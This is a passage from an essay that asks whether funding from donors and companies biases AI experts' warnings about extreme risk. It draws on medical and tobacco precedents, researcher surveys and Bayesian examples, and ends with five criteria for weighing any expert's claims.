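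In the earlier example, an effect of Cochrane's size would be noticeable but not devastating. If money made warnings 1.32 times as common, and every extra warning were false, the expert would give 528 warnings instead of 400. The same 160 would be correct, so a warning would raise the listener's estimate to 30 per cent instead of 40.

### Does this apply to a philanthropist?

A drug company earns more if a trial favours its drug, and it controls the product, the data and often the analysis. A donor who pays for research on AI risk usually lacks that control and has no sale that depends on the answer, which removes the most obvious motive for pressure. These are good reasons to expect the donor's money to have a smaller effect.

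But the explanation Cochrane suggested, that conclusions go beyond the data, can apply even when the funder has no product to sell, as long as the author knows what answer would please the funder. Donors can care about a cause as strongly as companies care about sales, and a researcher whose next grant depends on a cause may draw bolder conclusions in its favor.

The medical studies cannot show whether a foundation's grants also tilt results, because they compare industry funding with all other funding, including money from charities and governments. Any tilt from foundation grants would be part of the baseline.

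A direct test of whether philanthropic funding changes researchers' views would compare applicants to the same foundation who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups would have wanted the money and started with similar views, so if the winners later gave much higher estimates of the danger from AI, the grants would be a likely cause. Open Philanthropy's published grants are not enough for this test because they leave out rejected applicants.

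A clinical trial also differs from a warning about AI because it has a defined outcome, such as how many patients recover, and other groups can run a similar trial. No experiment yet gives an independent figure for the chance that people lose control of AI. The funding effect could be larger for such judgements than for trials, because less evidence constrains them. Even for basic science, less is known about industry's effect than for clinical trials, so it would be a mistake to simply apply the 1.32 figure to a forecast.

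The tobacco industry's history is a closer comparison in one respect. In 1954 the companies announced a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to support independent scientists. In 1986 the council said its spending of more than $130 million had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good. But lawyers, not scientists, usually decided what to fund, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They paid instead for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

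The council could distort the picture without any of these scientists lying. A philanthropist could do the same, perhaps without meaning to, by funding only people who accept a premise. The tobacco companies privately accepted that smoking was linked to cancer, whereas a donor who funds AI safety normally believes the warnings. Such a donor is less likely to suppress a result, but can still fund only one side.

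### How common is industry money in AI research?

The grants to AI safety researchers look unusual only when compared with academics who take no outside money, and few academics in AI take none. Abdalla and Abdalla collected the published CVs of research professors in computer science at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of Toronto, and counted grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. A broader count also included support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships and consulting.

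| Group | Direct grants or awards | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Faculty who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Berkeley computer science faculty | 18 of 45 (40%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |

The figures cover only professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish. They could not classify another 118 professors for direct grants, so the 77 were 29 per cent of everyone on the list. People who advertise a Google award on their websites may also be easier to classify than people with nothing to list, which would make the percentages too high. Four elite universities are also a poor sample of universities in general.

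The study also counts financial ties without measuring their effect on what anyone concluded. Its broader count includes both a professor who spent one summer at Microsoft as a student and one who runs a laboratory on Google's money. Abdalla and Abdalla say they do not mean to question individual researchers' integrity. They think repeated contact with a company's outlook can influence people even when no one intends to manipulate them. This is plausible, but their counts do not test it.

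The companies have products to sell, so they have a more direct stake than a philanthropist in what AI researchers say. But the distinction is not always clear. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. A foundation can be legally separate from a company while its founder's fortune still depends on the industry, which is also the concern about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares.

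If any financial tie disqualified an expert, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers in the study would be excluded, and the public would learn about AI from almost nobody who works on it. A usable test has to account for how strong a tie is and the direction in which it could bias the expert.

### Sincere experts, heard too often

A funder that gives worried experts a larger audience also affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Suppose the listener from the earlier example hears warnings from three independent experts, each with a 0.8 probability of warning if the risk is real and 0.3 if it is not. All three would warn in about 51 per cent of cases where the risk is real (0.8³) and in under 3 per cent where it is not (0.3³), so her estimate of the risk should rise from 20 to 83 per cent.

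Now suppose that a funder chose the three because they were worried, and paid for their centres, books and travel. If 30 per cent of a profession of 1,000 would warn of the risk even if it weren't real, the funder can always find three among those 300. The listener would hear three warnings whether or not the risk was real, so she learns nothing from them and should keep her estimate at 20 per cent. This is true even though each expert is sincere and none has changed what they say for money.

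Goldman made the related point that a hundred people who all repeat one guru's opinion add no evidence for it, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Experts who share a funder are rarely that uncritical, and each may have good reasons of their own. But the listener should not treat their opinions as fully independent.

Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, gives 11 people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 20 per cent for Bengio, 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton and more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. Ten of the 11 estimates are 10 per cent or more. The list mixes scientists with funders such as Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's move into AI, and Buterin, who made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute. The people listed also define catastrophe differently, some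 as extinction and others as a permanent loss of power.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk, published interviews in September 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledged that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Disclosing this helps, but people who see only a clip will not know about these limits.

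Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that before an event at Harvard, attendees gave a median probability of about 50 per cent to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The wording and dates differed, but not by enough to explain a tenfold gap without self-selection.

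### What the profession thinks

Surveys can correct for this by asking a whole profession, including people no funder has promoted. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series. Its 2023 round is the subject of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It published the newest round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. A team at University College London ran a larger survey in the middle of 2024, which O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

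| Survey | Researchers invited | Answers analysed | Main result on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| University College London, June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | About 3% name it as their main worry |

AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the newest round, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1 per cent or less, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

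Many researchers therefore share the funded experts' worry. Half of those who answered put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent or more, and few of them can have received grants to study it. However, the famous people on the list above are more worried than the typical respondent, with 10 of the 11 giving at least 10 per cent.

The difference is wider on policy. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was the choice of 34 per cent, while 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Only 9 per cent chose "much slower", up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Prominent calls for a halt therefore seem less representative of researchers' views on policy than of their views on the risk itself, although the question was about pace, not about banning superintelligence.

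These answers predate the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, polled AI authors in October 2026, and almost 40 per cent of the 103 respondents favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That sample is too small to show that opinion has moved.

The survey is not a neutral check either, because AI Impacts has had grants from Open Philanthropy. A critic of Russell's funding can therefore raise the same question about this evidence that his concern is widely shared. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to paying respondents about $50 each. The first point is less reassuring than she suggests,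 since the money may have been easy to find because the likely donors all share one concern.

Her evidence about the design is stronger. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. If activists had flooded the survey, removing the people most interested in the subject should have lowered the median.

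Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Non-response is a more serious problem in the newest round, because only about 10 per cent of those invited answered, down from 15 per cent. In the extreme case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the risk below 10 per cent, only about 4 per cent of those invited would put it at 10 per cent or more. Nothing suggests that the true share is near 4 per cent, but it could be much lower than 51 per cent.

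Respondents also answered similar questions inconsistently. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, their date was 2098. People whose answers differ by 56 years are probably not calculating the chance of extinction very carefully.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of answers, and alignment and control, which is close to Russell's subject, for another 4 per cent. The two surveys do not contradict each other, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is happening already. But funders of AI safety have drawn more attention to a concern that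 few researchers put first.

The London survey also had a low response rate. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started, but the 4,260 answers they analysed came to about 4 per cent of the people they invited. They sorted the topics by hand, so another team might have put some answers about losing control under existential risk.

### Experts who dismiss the risk

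The same calculation applies when industry money makes an expert reluctant to warn. Suppose he warns with probability 0.4 if a risk is real and 0.1 if it is not. In 1,000 cases, he reassures the listener about 120 of the 200 real risks and 720 of the 800 unreal ones. His reassurance lowers the listener's estimate that a risk is real from 20 per cent to only about 14, whereas the independent expert's would have lowered it to about 7.

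If the same industry-funded expert does warn, he is right in 80 cases out of 160, so her estimate rises to 50 per cent, which is higher than after the independent expert's warning. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, provided they really are against that interest.

Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is the best-known sceptic of extreme risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate as under 0.01 per cent, about 2,000 times lower than Bengio's. While at Meta, he was paid by a company that heavy regulation would have hurt, which is a more direct personal interest than a grant to a university. A critic who discounts Russell's views because of his centre's funding has to discount LeCun's reassurance at least as much. The money doesn't refute either man's arguments, and the most useful evidence of whether it influenced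 them would be what each said before receiving it.

The surveys give a little evidence that industry jobs do not strongly suppress concern. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that similar shares of academic and industry researchers named existential risk. This is a weak test because at most 23 per cent of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, so perhaps 30 of them named the risk, too few to reveal a modest difference. The AI Impacts survey of 2023 also found a median of at least 5 per cent in both groups. The newest round of that survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the journals and conferences it draws on.

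People who work at AI companies and warn about them are harder to classify. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. A warning could hurt her employer by encouraging regulation, or help it by making its product sound powerful. When it is this unclear whether a warning serves the speaker's interest, listeners have no good reason to give it more or less weight.

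### Five criteria for any expert

These tests apply equally to someone who warns and someone who reassures.

- **Disclosure.** Does the expert say who pays, in the place where people hear the claim? Schmidt once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding. Disclosure alone proves little, because it tells listeners that a conflict exists but not how much it matters.
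- **Timing.** Did the expert hold the view before the money, or any prospect of it? If so, the money did not create it, although it may have kept it alive or made it louder. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting on academics who took industry money after publishing views that suited the industry, and then published more of them without disclosing the tie. An early opinion does not excuse that.
- **Dependence.** What would the expert lose if the funder left? Salary, the share of a group's budget and the number of other likely funders all matter. The Vector Institute, a Toronto AI centre, gets about a third of its money from industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla think it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing that much has no effect on what it says in public.
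- **The sponsor's stake.** What does the funder gain if people believe the expert? A company whose sales depend on the answer has a stronger reason to press than a donor who cares about a cause. A donor with investments in the industry falls somewhere between, and the listener has to work out which answer the investments favour.
- **Agreement from people without the money.** Do experts with other funders, or with interests that run the other way, say the same? A broad survey is the best check if enough people answer it.

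Timing and agreement usually deserve the most weight, because a listener can check them without guessing at anyone's motives. Dependence and the sponsor's stake show only that pressure was possible. Someone whose budget depends on a single donor may have resisted that pressure completely. The simplest sign that he did is that he held the same view when nobody was paying for it, or that people with no such donor reached it on their own.
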